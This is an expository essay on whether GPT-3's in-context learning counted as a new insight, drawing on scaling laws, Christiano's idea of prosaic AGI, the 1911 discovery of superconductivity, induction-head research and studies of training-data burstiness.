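# Capability surprises without new methods: GPT-3's in-context learning and surprise as a test for new insight

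## Scaled-up language models and the idea of general AI without new insights

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the program behaves, while its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. A user who typed a few worked examples of a task, such as English phrases with their French translations, could often get GPT-3 to continue with new cases, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for that task. Several of the nineteen researchers whom Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed about the recent history of their field remembered this as a shock. Yet *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, described the work as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2.

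GPT-3 bears on an old disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Some researchers expect that enlarging and refining present methods will be enough to build one, while others think a new insight is needed first. GPT-3 showed unexpected abilities using a familiar method, so it is unclear which view it supports.

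### Language models, loss and scaling laws

A modern language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose parameters are set by training. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Because the correct next token is already in the text, nobody has to label the data, and training can use very large amounts of text. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens during training. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a network design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

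Training on a large, general body of text is called pretraining. Before GPT-3, a team that wanted a model for a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, would normally add fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples that changes the model's parameters again. Brown and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and kept the parameters fixed. They described the task in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also contains worked examples, usually between 10 and 100 for GPT-3. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model does a task better because of what is in its prompt.

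Engineers judge pretraining by the loss, the average error of the model's predictions. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. At one tenth it is 2.3, and at complete certainty it is zero. Researchers average this over a long text kept out of the training data. The average cannot reach zero on ordinary writing, because people do not write that predictably.

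In January 2020, a few months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how the loss changes with size. They trained transformers of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the results lay close to a smooth curve. For models with ample data and training time, their fit is

L(N) = (K / N)^0.076

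where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and K a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, that depends on how one divides text into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. With GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters the formula yields a loss of about 2.3, as if the model gave the right token a probability of one in ten every time. With 175 billion it yields about 1.6, or one in five. These two figures only illustrate the curve, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 for less time than the formula assumes.

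A fitted curve of this kind is called a scaling law, and scaling means using more parameters, data and computation while leaving the method essentially unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar curves for data and for computation. The computation curve is flatter still, with ten times as much computation lowering the loss by about 11 per cent. The three also have to grow together. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues compare them to the reagents in a chemical reaction, where a shortage of any one limits the yield. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the recommended proportions in 2022, so the general shape of the curve has held up better than the advice first drawn from it.

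GPT-3 was a severe test of the scaling trend that Kaplan and colleagues had measured, because it lay two orders of magnitude beyond their measurements. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found at most a slight departure from the predicted line, so in this respect the results were unsurprising.

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason the loss follows such a curve "unclear", even after years of measurements. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as an empirical model that is valid over the range where it was fitted, and adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes the same view, though it notes that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. It adds that scaling laws predict technical measurements,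 not how useful a system will be to its users. Its example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

There is a similar gap between the loss and particular skills. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and nobody can tell from the formula whether a model with a loss of 1.6 will be able to add, translate or write a program. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the temperature on a given day. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable individual skills are, but the difference between loss and skills is enough to explain how OpenAI could forecast GPT-3's loss with some accuracy while other researchers were surprised by what the model could do.

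### Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote about the possibility that general AI might arrive without new insights, which he called "prosaic" AGI. He meant a system that can replicate human behaviour and that people build without uncovering any "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" or "unknown unknowns".

Christiano was interested in alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. He argued that if AGI comes from techniques researchers already have, they can start on the problem at once, because they know roughly what sort of system they will have to align and would learn little they need by waiting for the finished one. He thought the chance of prosaic AGI was reasonable, more than 10 per cent, mainly because over three decades learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done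 surprisingly well against approaches that required an understanding of how to think. He had in mind a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward signal, and his argument did not involve language models.

Checking Christiano's two conditions takes different kinds of evidence. A historian could in principle settle whether an idea was new by comparing the finished system with the earlier literature. An unknown unknown is something nobody had thought to wonder about, so to find out whether there was one, the historian would have to learn what people had been thinking about. Open questions that people were already asking do not count. Christiano expected the builders of prosaic AGI to find out which approach works and to work out many details of designing and training large models, and he did not think this would make the result less prosaic.

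Engineers may combine familiar parts and find that the resulting system does something nobody had asked about. GPT-3 looks like such a case in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey from Stanford University by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021). They write that the technology behind GPT-3 and similar models is not new, since deep neural networks and training on unlabelled text have both existed for decades. They also describe in-context learning as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". If both statements are right, GPT-3 showed an unforeseen ability without any new idea behind it.

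Each of them can be challenged, however. Old techniques can still yield a new idea about intelligence, and someone might say that discovering what next-word prediction can lead to gave us such an idea. As for foresight, Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of in-context learning. They reasoned that if the loss improves smoothly with scale, this ability might improve too, and they presented GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. For anyone who had reasoned this way beforehand, the result answered an open question, however large the improvement was.

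Christiano added that people who built prosaic AGI would certainly learn something, and the first lesson he listed was that the absence of qualitatively new ideas is "itself surprising". This fits his modest estimate of the probability of prosaic AGI. It also means that a development can surprise people because it contains no new idea, if they had believed one was necessary.

Paul Christiano later described prosaic AI more loosely. In an August 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, published as *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he spoke of AI built with "an extrapolation of existing techniques", and the group's summary describes prosaic AI as AI that looks like current systems. Both descriptions concern the method and omit the earlier condition about unknown unknowns. Christiano also expected learning to play a part in powerful AI even if other techniques were used too, which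 suggests that a future system could be prosaic in some components and novel in others.

### Why the dispute needs a criterion

Researchers were arguing over the need for new insights well before GPT-3, usually without saying what would count as one. Sam Bowman, then a professor at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that his field had assumed transformers would not get much better than BERT, a 2018 Google model, "without new breakthroughs". But as he checked results submitted to a public leaderboard, he noticed that more and more of them came from scaling up old or simple ideas. In 2020 other critics, whom Brown and colleagues quote, argued that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues replied that GPT-3, without any examples, scored 76 per cent on a test of supplying the last word of a passage, eight points above the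 previous best. The argument continued after GPT-3. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that in 2022 he thought the people who believed scaling would lead to general intelligence were the "completely crazy" wing of the field, and that he dismissed them until ChatGPT came out.

Someone who said in 2019 that language models would need a breakthrough to go much further could respond to GPT-3 in two ways. They could concede the point, because OpenAI had mostly made an existing kind of model bigger, or they could claim to have been right, because in-context learning at this level was the breakthrough. Believers in scaling can similarly describe any new technique as a refinement of existing methods, as one might describe Hoffmann and colleagues' revision of the ratio of data to parameters. Unless "new insight" has a fixed meaning, the claims "current methods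 will suffice" and "new insights are needed" are both compatible with almost any course of events. "Current" also needs a date, since the methods of 2026 include things that were research results in 2020.

The answer also matters for planning. Christiano told AI Impacts that if AGI did not come from the kind of learning system he was working on, his approach to alignment might be useless, or might share subproblems with whatever approach was needed instead. He also said that learning this would greatly change his estimate of when AGI will arrive, though he had no strong opinion on in which direction.

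Two candidate criteria for new insight follow Christiano's conditions fairly closely. Under a *method criterion*, a development contains a new insight if people built or trained the system using something that the earlier published recipe lacked, other than more of the same ingredients. The evidence is mostly written, and for GPT-3 it consists of OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The main difference in design between the two models is a change to the pattern in which some layers relate tokens to one another.

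Under a *surprise criterion*, a development contains a new insight if informed people gave it a low probability before they saw it, regardless of how it was built. The evidence is any forecasts recorded beforehand or, if there are none, what people like Bowman and Dugan remember expecting.

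## What was new in GPT-3: method, finding or understanding

Applying the method criterion means comparing the recipes for GPT-2 and GPT-3, both of which OpenAI published. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described GPT-2, and a year later Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 largely by how it differed from GPT-2. The table draws on both papers. In it, a petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine performing a million billion operations a second for a day, and the context window is the longest stretch of text the model can take in at once.

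| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Context window | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Attention | dense in every layer | dense and sparse in alternation |
| Training text | 40 GB of web pages | 300 billion tokens, mostly from 570 GB of filtered web pages |
| Computation for training | tens of petaflop/s-days | several thousand petaflop/s-days |
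| Worked examples in the prompt | on a few tasks | on almost every task, in varying numbers |

Most of these rows differ only in quantity. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's way of dividing text into tokens and its rule for setting the parameters before training. They also deliberately left out improvements that researchers had made to language models over the previous two years, although they thought it very likely that some of these would have raised GPT-3's scores. This made GPT-3's design more conservative than those of several of its contemporaries. They chose the simpler design because they wanted to study in-context learning and because a model of this size was already complicated enough.

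### A test for new methods

A development has methodological novelty if it meets the method criterion. One way to check is to ask whether a competent team with the earlier paper, a great deal of money and good engineers could have built the new system. If so, the method was not new. Engineering here has to mean applying and adapting published techniques. If it also included inventing whatever the team needed, no method would ever count as new.

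The parts of GPT-3 that are hard to classify are sparse attention, the filtering of the training text, the engineering of the training run and the examples in the prompt.

A transformer uses attention to relate tokens to one another. In dense attention, the network computes, for each token, a weight for every earlier token, which sets how much information it takes from that token. The work grows with the square of the text's length, so going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens quadruples it. In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) reduced this growth to the length times its square root. In one of their patterns, some of the attention covers only a token's nearest predecessors and the rest covers earlier tokens at regular intervals, so information from any token can still reach any later one in two steps. For 2,048 tokens, this means about 93,000 weights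 instead of 4.2 million, ignoring constant factors.

Child and colleagues published sparse attention shortly after GPT-2 appeared and about a year before GPT-3, so a team that followed the literature would have had the technique, even though it was not in the GPT-2 paper. There is some evidence that a team could have managed without it. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes a 20-billion-parameter model whose design largely follows GPT-3's. According to the survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), its builders used only dense layers, to keep the implementation simple, and the model gained far more from five examples in the prompt than GPT-3 models of similar size. The builders also changed other things, including the training text and how the network represents token positions, so the comparison cannot show what sparse attention contributed to GPT-3. It does suggest that in-context learning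 does not depend on sparse attention, at least at about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

The sources of the training text changed, as well as the amount. Radford and colleagues had avoided Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, because much of it was unintelligible, and instead used pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Brown and colleagues needed more text, so they went back to Common Crawl. They kept the pages that most resembled high-quality reference texts and removed near-duplicates, which cut 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. They also sampled the better sources more often during training, so the model was trained on all of Wikipedia more than three times but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

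The GPT-2 recipe did not include this filter, so it is a new piece of method, though a small one. A careful reader could have found the main idea in the GPT-2 paper, which mentions that two earlier researchers got their best results from the part of Common Crawl that most resembled their target. The change in training text may have mattered more for particular results. Radford and colleagues deliberately removed pages in other languages from GPT-2's training data, whereas 7 per cent of the words in GPT-3's were not English, and that alone would help GPT-3 to translate.

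OpenAI's engineers also had to make the training run work. They divided the model among many processors to avoid running out of memory, splitting both the individual matrix multiplications and the sequence of layers. They chose how much text to use for each parameter update with a measurement from earlier published research. Child and colleagues had already published ways to make transformers with many layers easier to train, including saving memory by recomputing attention weights instead of storing them. A bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, and retraining the model to fix this would have cost too much.

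It is hard to say how much of this work was invention, because engineers seldom publish every problem they had to solve. The best evidence that others could have done it is that, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, other teams built language models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. The largest of these was only a tenth of GPT-3's size, so the last step may have taken some unpublished ingenuity.

Before GPT-3, Radford and colleagues had already put examples in GPT-2's prompts. To get it to translate, they gave it pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, followed by a new English sentence and another equals sign. For factual questions, they began the prompt with sample questions and answers. Brown and colleagues said the GPT-2 work lacked a systematic study, so they tested eight sizes of model on more than two dozen datasets, with no example, one example or many in the prompt.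 The method criterion does not strictly cover prompting, which happens after a system is finished. A wholly original way of using a finished model should also count as a new technique, but GPT-3's prompting was not wholly original.

On this evidence, a well-funded team that had read the literature could probably have built GPT-3, or something close to it, in 2020. It would also have needed a reason to spend the money. The GPT-NeoX-20B team could see from OpenAI's results that a large model would be worth the effort, but nobody starting from the GPT-2 paper could be sure of that.

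GPT-2 also introduced little new method. Radford and colleagues reused the design of OpenAI's first GPT model with a few modifications, and the smallest of their four models was the same size as the original. So if either GPT-2 or GPT-3 was a breakthrough, it must have been for some reason other than its method.

### Technique, finding and understanding

People use "insight" for at least three things. A new method is a new way of building, training or using systems. A new finding is a fact about what a known method does. A new understanding is an explanation of why the method does this, good enough to predict what will happen in untried cases. Researchers can have any one of these without the others.

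GPT-3 contained very little new technique, but Brown and colleagues' findings with it were substantial. On the same French-to-English test, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and GPT-3 scored 39.2 with examples in its prompt. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 answered 4.1 per cent correctly and GPT-3 answered 29.9 per cent correctly.

The effect of putting worked examples in the prompt is more informative. On a test of supplying a passage's last word, examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 per cent and raised GPT-3's by 10 per cent. So the larger model was better at using examples, in addition to whatever else it had learned in training. On many other tasks, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores grew with model size. Exceptions included judging whether one statement follows from another and some reading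 comprehension tests, on which GPT-3 still did badly.

Brown and colleagues did not explain these results, and they chose terms that left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. They did have a partial explanation from the GPT-2 work. Radford and colleagues had pointed out that ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of tasks, such as a French phrase with its English meaning beside it. They speculated that a large enough model would begin to perform such tasks because doing so would improve its predictions. This is a reason to expect some ability of the kind, but it is not enough to predict how large a model has to be or which tasks will remain difficult.

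Christiano's two conditions for prosaic AGI fit this scheme fairly well. A fundamentally new idea about the nature of intelligence would normally be a new understanding, and an unknown unknown becomes a new finding once somebody discovers it. GPT-3 came with hardly any new technique and no worked-out explanation, so any case for calling it a new insight has to rest on what OpenAI found.

### Two verdicts from 2020

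The philosopher David Chalmers took roughly this position in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a 2020 collection by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. He wrote that GPT-3 contains "no major new technology" and is basically a scaled-up GPT-2. He still thought it was one of the most interesting and important AI systems anyone had produced, because it showed hints of general intelligence.

One of Chalmers's examples dates from graduate school, when his fellow student Melanie Mitchell spent years writing Copycat, a program that solves letter puzzles such as what iijjkk changes to if abc changes to abd. Mitchell later tried the puzzles on GPT-3, which OpenAI had not fine-tuned for them. It did a reasonable job, answering iijjll to this one, though it was not as good as Copycat. Chalmers was impressed that a program with no special preparation could do it at all, and he saw in GPT-3 a possible "mindless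 path" to AGI. He argued that GPT-3 is trained only to analyse the statistics of language, but that doing this really well takes some of the capacities of general intelligence. This is a claim about where a known technique can lead. Chalmers made it cautiously and still thought human-level AGI was probably decades away.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who worked in machine learning and had written a good deal about GPT-2, was much less impressed. In *GPT-3*, posted in late May immediately after OpenAI released the paper, he called the new model "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance, he wrote, because it showed how powerful much larger transformers were before people knew this. By 2020 everyone knew, so GPT-3 was "the furthest thing from a fundamental advance". He thought that any of the three large models built in between deserved the name GPT-3 just as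 much. He also believed that Radford and colleagues had used no examples in their prompts. They used none for summarisation but did use them for translation and question answering, so his case against the novelty of few-shot prompting was stronger than he realised.

His argument makes novelty depend on what people already know. GPT-2's recipe was hardly more original than GPT-3's, so the difference in novelty must come from what people knew when each model came out. If OpenAI had skipped GPT-2 and gone straight to 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 would have been the same system, but by nostalgebraist's standard it would have been a fundamental advance. That sounds strange if an advance is a property of the system, but it makes sense if an advance is a finding, because a finding is new only the first time.

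The argument also depends on the two findings being the same and on everyone having already known the result. Readers of the post questioned whether everyone had. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the GPT-2 paper had predicted that a larger model of the same design would be more capable and more general, and that OpenAI had now confirmed this. The writer of another comment had known that larger transformers kept improving but had not quite believed that this would continue. GPT-3 raised his confidence from perhaps 60 per cent to 90 that language models could be scaled up, so his earlier belief was a good guess rather than knowledge.

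In a later review of his own post, nostalgebraist still endorsed most of it. He admitted he had assumed an established consensus that scaled-up transformers are fundamentally like smaller ones, when there clearly was none, but he still believed the claim itself. He also withdrew his remark that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting one imaginable on transformers. He now wrote that it crossed a larger gap in scale than earlier work, and that it is valuable to know what happens there even if the answer is "nothing especially novel".

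Without the consensus, his original verdict no longer follows from the standard he first used. If informed people disagreed in May 2020 about how transformers would behave at a much larger scale, GPT-3 gave many of them new evidence, so by the reasoning he had applied to GPT-2 it was an advance of some kind. How large an advance depends on how confident people had been beforehand.

The exchange with Kokotajlo also suggests a distinction between a result nobody has demonstrated and one nobody expects. OpenAI's result was new because nobody had trained such a model before, but it was only a mild surprise to a reader who already thought it more likely than not.

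### Superconductivity in 1911

Physics has a well-documented case in which technique, finding and understanding arrived at different times. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes and his colleagues in Leiden discovered superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some materials at very low temperatures. *The discovery of superconductivity* (van Delft and Kes, 2010) reconstructs the work from Kamerlingh Onnes's notebooks.

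Kamerlingh Onnes had been measuring the resistance of cold metals for years, partly because he wanted a convenient thermometer. With liquid hydrogen he could reach 14 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and after he liquefied helium in July 1908 he could hope to reach about 1 kelvin. Physicists disagreed about what he would find. Lord Kelvin had proposed that resistance would fall to a minimum and then climb to infinity as the electrons lost their mobility near absolute zero.

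The measurement was old, but extending it to the new range took nearly three years. In 1910 the Leiden team tried to measure a platinum resistor in helium transferred from the liquefier to a separate vessel, but the heat stored in the resistor made the helium boil away. They spent another nine months on a new vessel, with a glass siphon cooled by liquid air and a stirrer that a motor moved with a magnet. The test for new methods gives much the same result here as for GPT-3. The central procedure was familiar, and whatever was original was in the equipment that made it possible at the new scale. The Leiden team probably had to invent more than OpenAI did.

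On 8 April 1911 Kamerlingh Onnes's team cooled mercury to about 3 kelvin and found that its resistance was practically zero. He had expected this. He had concluded from a measurement on platinum the previous December that Kelvin's theory was wrong and that a sufficiently pure metal would lose its resistance altogether. He had chosen mercury partly because he could purify it by distillation. Three weeks later he told the Dutch academy of sciences that the experiment had confirmed his predictions.

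In May, the team let the mercury warm up slowly and got an unexpected result. The mercury's resistance stayed tiny until just above 4.2 kelvin and then grew almost 400-fold within a tenth of a degree. His model did not allow for such an abrupt change. In October, the team measured the jump again and found that it happened within a hundredth of a degree.

A satisfactory explanation took much longer. In a second article under the same title, van Delft and Kes (2011) date it to 1957, when Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer published the BCS theory. Until then, physicists had to find the limits of superconductivity largely by experiment. Kamerlingh Onnes discovered that mercury mixed with small amounts of other metals lost its resistance just as pure mercury did, so much of the purification had been unnecessary. He also hoped to build superconducting coils with magnetic fields of 100,000 gauss, but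 found in 1914 that a field of only 600 gauss destroyed superconductivity in lead. Powerful superconducting magnets did not appear until the 1960s.

The discovery of superconductivity in 1911 already seems to count as a new insight, even though the measurement was familiar and nobody could explain the result until 1957. So an unexplained finding from a known technique can be a new insight, which is the best reason to take seriously the claim that GPT-3 contained one.

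Such a claim would need something like the jump in mercury's resistance, which was sharp and contradicted Kamerlingh Onnes's own model. Brown and colleagues reported mostly smooth improvement in a direction that the GPT-2 work had already indicated. GPT-3's overall performance therefore resembles the result of April 1911, which Kamerlingh Onnes had predicted, more than the jump he saw in May. Researchers have disagreed about whether any of GPT-3's individual skills appeared as abruptly as that jump.

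## In-context learning and whether it was new in kind

GPT-3 could have shown a new kind of behaviour even if its scores rose smoothly. Whether it did depends on what GPT-3 does with the examples in its prompt, how a program trained to predict text comes to do this, and what earlier networks could do.

### One task with and without examples

Brown and colleagues define in-context learning as the model taking the task from its prompt and completing further cases "simply by predicting what comes next". They describe two nested loops. The outer loop is pretraining, which slowly adjusts the parameters over billions of tokens. The inner loop is the processing of a single prompt, which changes the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to make a prediction) but not its parameters.

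One of their tests asks GPT-3 to remove stray symbols from a word. A prompt for it could look like this:

```
Remove the extra symbols from the word.
g!a.r/d e.n = garden
w/i.n!t e/r = winter
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =
```

The model computes a probability for every token that could follow the last equals sign. The software that runs it adds a probable token to the text, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. Brown and colleagues kept the four most promising partial answers at each step and chose among them at the end. Deleting the garden and winter lines makes the prompt zero-shot, and deleting only one of them makes it one-shot. The same 175 billion parameters process all three versions.

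GPT-3 recovered the original word in 8 per cent of cases with no examples, 45 per cent with one example and 67 per cent with a hundred. The table gives its percentage accuracy on this and five other tests that Brown and colleagues ran.

| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
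| Word analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 much more on some tasks than on others. It did well on TriviaQA without any, since the answers come from facts it absorbed in pretraining. With many examples, it beat a fine-tuned system that scored 68.0 and could search 21 million documents. On WebQuestions, examples almost tripled its score. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of those questions or answers may have been unfamiliar to GPT-3. If so, the examples mainly showed it what sort of answer to give.

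The passage test shows this effect more clearly. Nothing in the passage indicates that the answer must be exactly one word that ends the sentence, so a language model also gives probability to longer continuations. Several fill-in-the-blank examples make the format clear. A single example lowered the score compared with zero-shot, perhaps because the model needs several to pick up the pattern, although the zero-shot prompt was also worded differently.

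Brown and colleagues also found that additional examples improve accuracy on the symbol test more for larger models. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores widens with model size, though they warn that this average is only a rough guide because it mixes very different tasks.

No model of any size could reverse the letters of a word, even with a hundred examples, although a person would understand the rule after one or two. GPT-3 divides text into tokens that usually cover several letters, so it has no direct access to spelling, which may partly explain the failure. Symbols between the letters probably break a word into smaller tokens, which may be why the task of removing them was easier.

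GPT-3 also did little better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On a deliberately difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, all the smaller models scored at chance, and GPT-3 did better only in the third of three rounds. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was a cause, since it processes text in one direction only and these tasks require looking back and comparing two passages.

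### How predicting text can lead to it

Pretraining favours parameter changes that lower the average loss, and a network can lower its loss by using the earlier part of a document to predict the later part. Suppose a novel introduces a family with an invented surname. The network cannot predict the surname the first time, but it can predict later mentions if information from the first one reaches them. Memorising the surname would help only with this novel, while a general procedure for reusing what came earlier lowers the loss on almost every document. Training therefore tends to build such a procedure.

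Structured text such as a vocabulary list, a table or a page of quiz questions also becomes easier to predict after a few entries, if the network uses the format and the relation between the parts of each entry. A few-shot prompt is an artificial document of this kind, written so that its most probable continuation is the answer the user wants.

Researchers who wanted one model to do many tasks were training it on several labelled datasets at once. Radford and colleagues looked to ordinary text instead because this approach might require people to make hundreds or thousands of datasets. They pointed out that each dataset, together with its training goal, counts as only one example of a task, and machine learning systems needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well. Brown and colleagues thought that pretraining on enough text supplies a broad range of tasks without anyone having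 to make these datasets.

This explains why training should produce some ability to use the context, but not what the network computes. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, eight of whom had also co-written the GPT-3 paper, found part of the answer.

### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each with its own weights for how much information every token takes from the tokens before it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a pair of heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern. If token A came before token B earlier in the text, and A now appears again, the pair makes B more probable.

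For example, the opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions the Dursley family several times. Suppose the name consists of the two tokens "Durs" and "ley". At each "ley", the first head records that the preceding token was "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, the second head compares it with the preceding tokens recorded at all earlier positions. It finds a match at the earlier "ley", gives that position most of its attention weight, and raises the probability of "ley" as the next token. The second head is the induction head. It depends on the first head's output, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to form one.

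The procedure works for any A and B, and Olsson and colleagues used this fact to identify induction heads. They gave the models sequences of random tokens, where stored knowledge about language could not help, and repeated each sequence. They then selected the heads that attended to the right place and copied the token there.

They also needed a measure of in-context learning that did not depend on a particular task, and took the idea from Kaplan and colleagues. Their score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. It is measured in nats, the unit of loss under natural logarithms. If the model doesn't use the additional 450 tokens, the score is about zero.

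They followed 34 transformers through training. For the models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 nats early on, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A score of 0.15 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability about 16 per cent higher at position 500 than at position 50, and a score of 0.4 means about 50 per cent higher. For the large models, this window covered only 1 or 2 per cent of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. The one-layer model had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

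To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers altered the network so that a single layer could form one. One-layer models then went through the change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. The researchers also removed heads from trained models one at a time and found that in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

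The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did no such removals on their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, and they had only about fifteen snapshots of each model's training. They also note that the two changes could have a common cause. The network could be learning in that window how to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads possible and perhaps other mechanisms too.

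Olsson and colleagues' findings in the 13-billion-parameter model do bring copying closer to the tasks in GPT-3's prompts. Some heads that passed the test on random tokens also did more abstract work. One was given a sentence in English and French followed by its German translation, and at each step of the German it attended to the English and French words for what should come next. Another handled an invented classification task in which each line had a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a number from 0 to 3 for that combination of categories, as in "June grape: 1". When the number was due, the head placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination, even when all the words were different. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads match tokens by similarity of meaning as well as by identity, and so complete a pattern by analogy. They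 could not work out the details in a model of that size.

### Almost the same score at every size

After the abrupt change, the score was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues also calculated the score from other pairs of positions in the text and found only small differences between models. By some of these definitions, the smaller models did slightly more in-context learning.

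This appears to contradict Brown and colleagues' finding that larger models make better use of examples. But a large model predicts better than a small one at every position, and it gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens. After that, both lower their loss by about the same amount. The same reduction is probably harder to achieve when the loss is already lower, so the large model may be doing something more difficult to get the same score.

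The two groups also measured different things. Olsson and colleagues averaged the loss over all kinds of text, while Brown and colleagues counted correct answers on chosen tasks. Suppose a prompt's examples multiply the probability of the right answer by one and a half. A small model that goes from 1 to 1.5 per cent will still almost always be wrong, whereas a large model that goes from 40 to 60 per cent will often change from a wrong answer to the right one. The same improvement in loss can therefore produce very different gains in accuracy.

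In-context learning, in the broad sense of using earlier text to predict later text, appears in tiny transformers, so GPT-3's size was not what first made it possible. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of induction heads in GPT-2, though they seem to work somewhat differently there. The first head copies the position of an earlier "Durs", and the induction head attends to the token after that position. The abrupt change resembles the jump in mercury's resistance in that it is sharp and surprised the researchers. But it happens during training, so it gives no reason to expect a jump between a model of GPT-2's size and one of GPT-3's.

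### Why ordinary text produces the ability

Induction heads explain how a transformer might use its context, but a network can often lower its loss by memorising instead. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which kinds of training data push a transformer towards using its context.

They used images from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets with 20 drawings of each, because images made it easy to control the statistics. Every training sequence had eight images, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth image whose label a small transformer had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could solve the task by storing the labels in its parameters, which the researchers call in-weights learning. In some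 sequences, which they call bursty, the ninth image's character also appeared three times among the first eight images, so the model could instead copy the label from the sequence.

After training, they tested the two abilities separately. For in-context learning, they showed the model two characters it had never seen, four times each, and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random for every test. Guessing would be right half the time. For in-weights learning, they used characters from training with their usual labels and left the answer out of the context.

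Burstier training sequences led to better in-context learning and worse in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect, and the model needed both burstiness and many rare characters to learn in context. In-context learning also improved when a character could have several labels, as long as its label stayed the same within a sequence. To the researchers' surprise, greater variety among the drawings of a character also helped, because it hampered memorising more than use of the context.

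Natural language has similar properties. Most words are rare, but a rare word that appears once in a document is likely to appear again soon. Many words change meaning between contexts but keep the same meaning within a passage. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common. When Chan and colleagues gave their characters such frequencies, a single model could both use the context for new characters and remember the most common old ones. With equal frequencies, it could only use the context for new characters.

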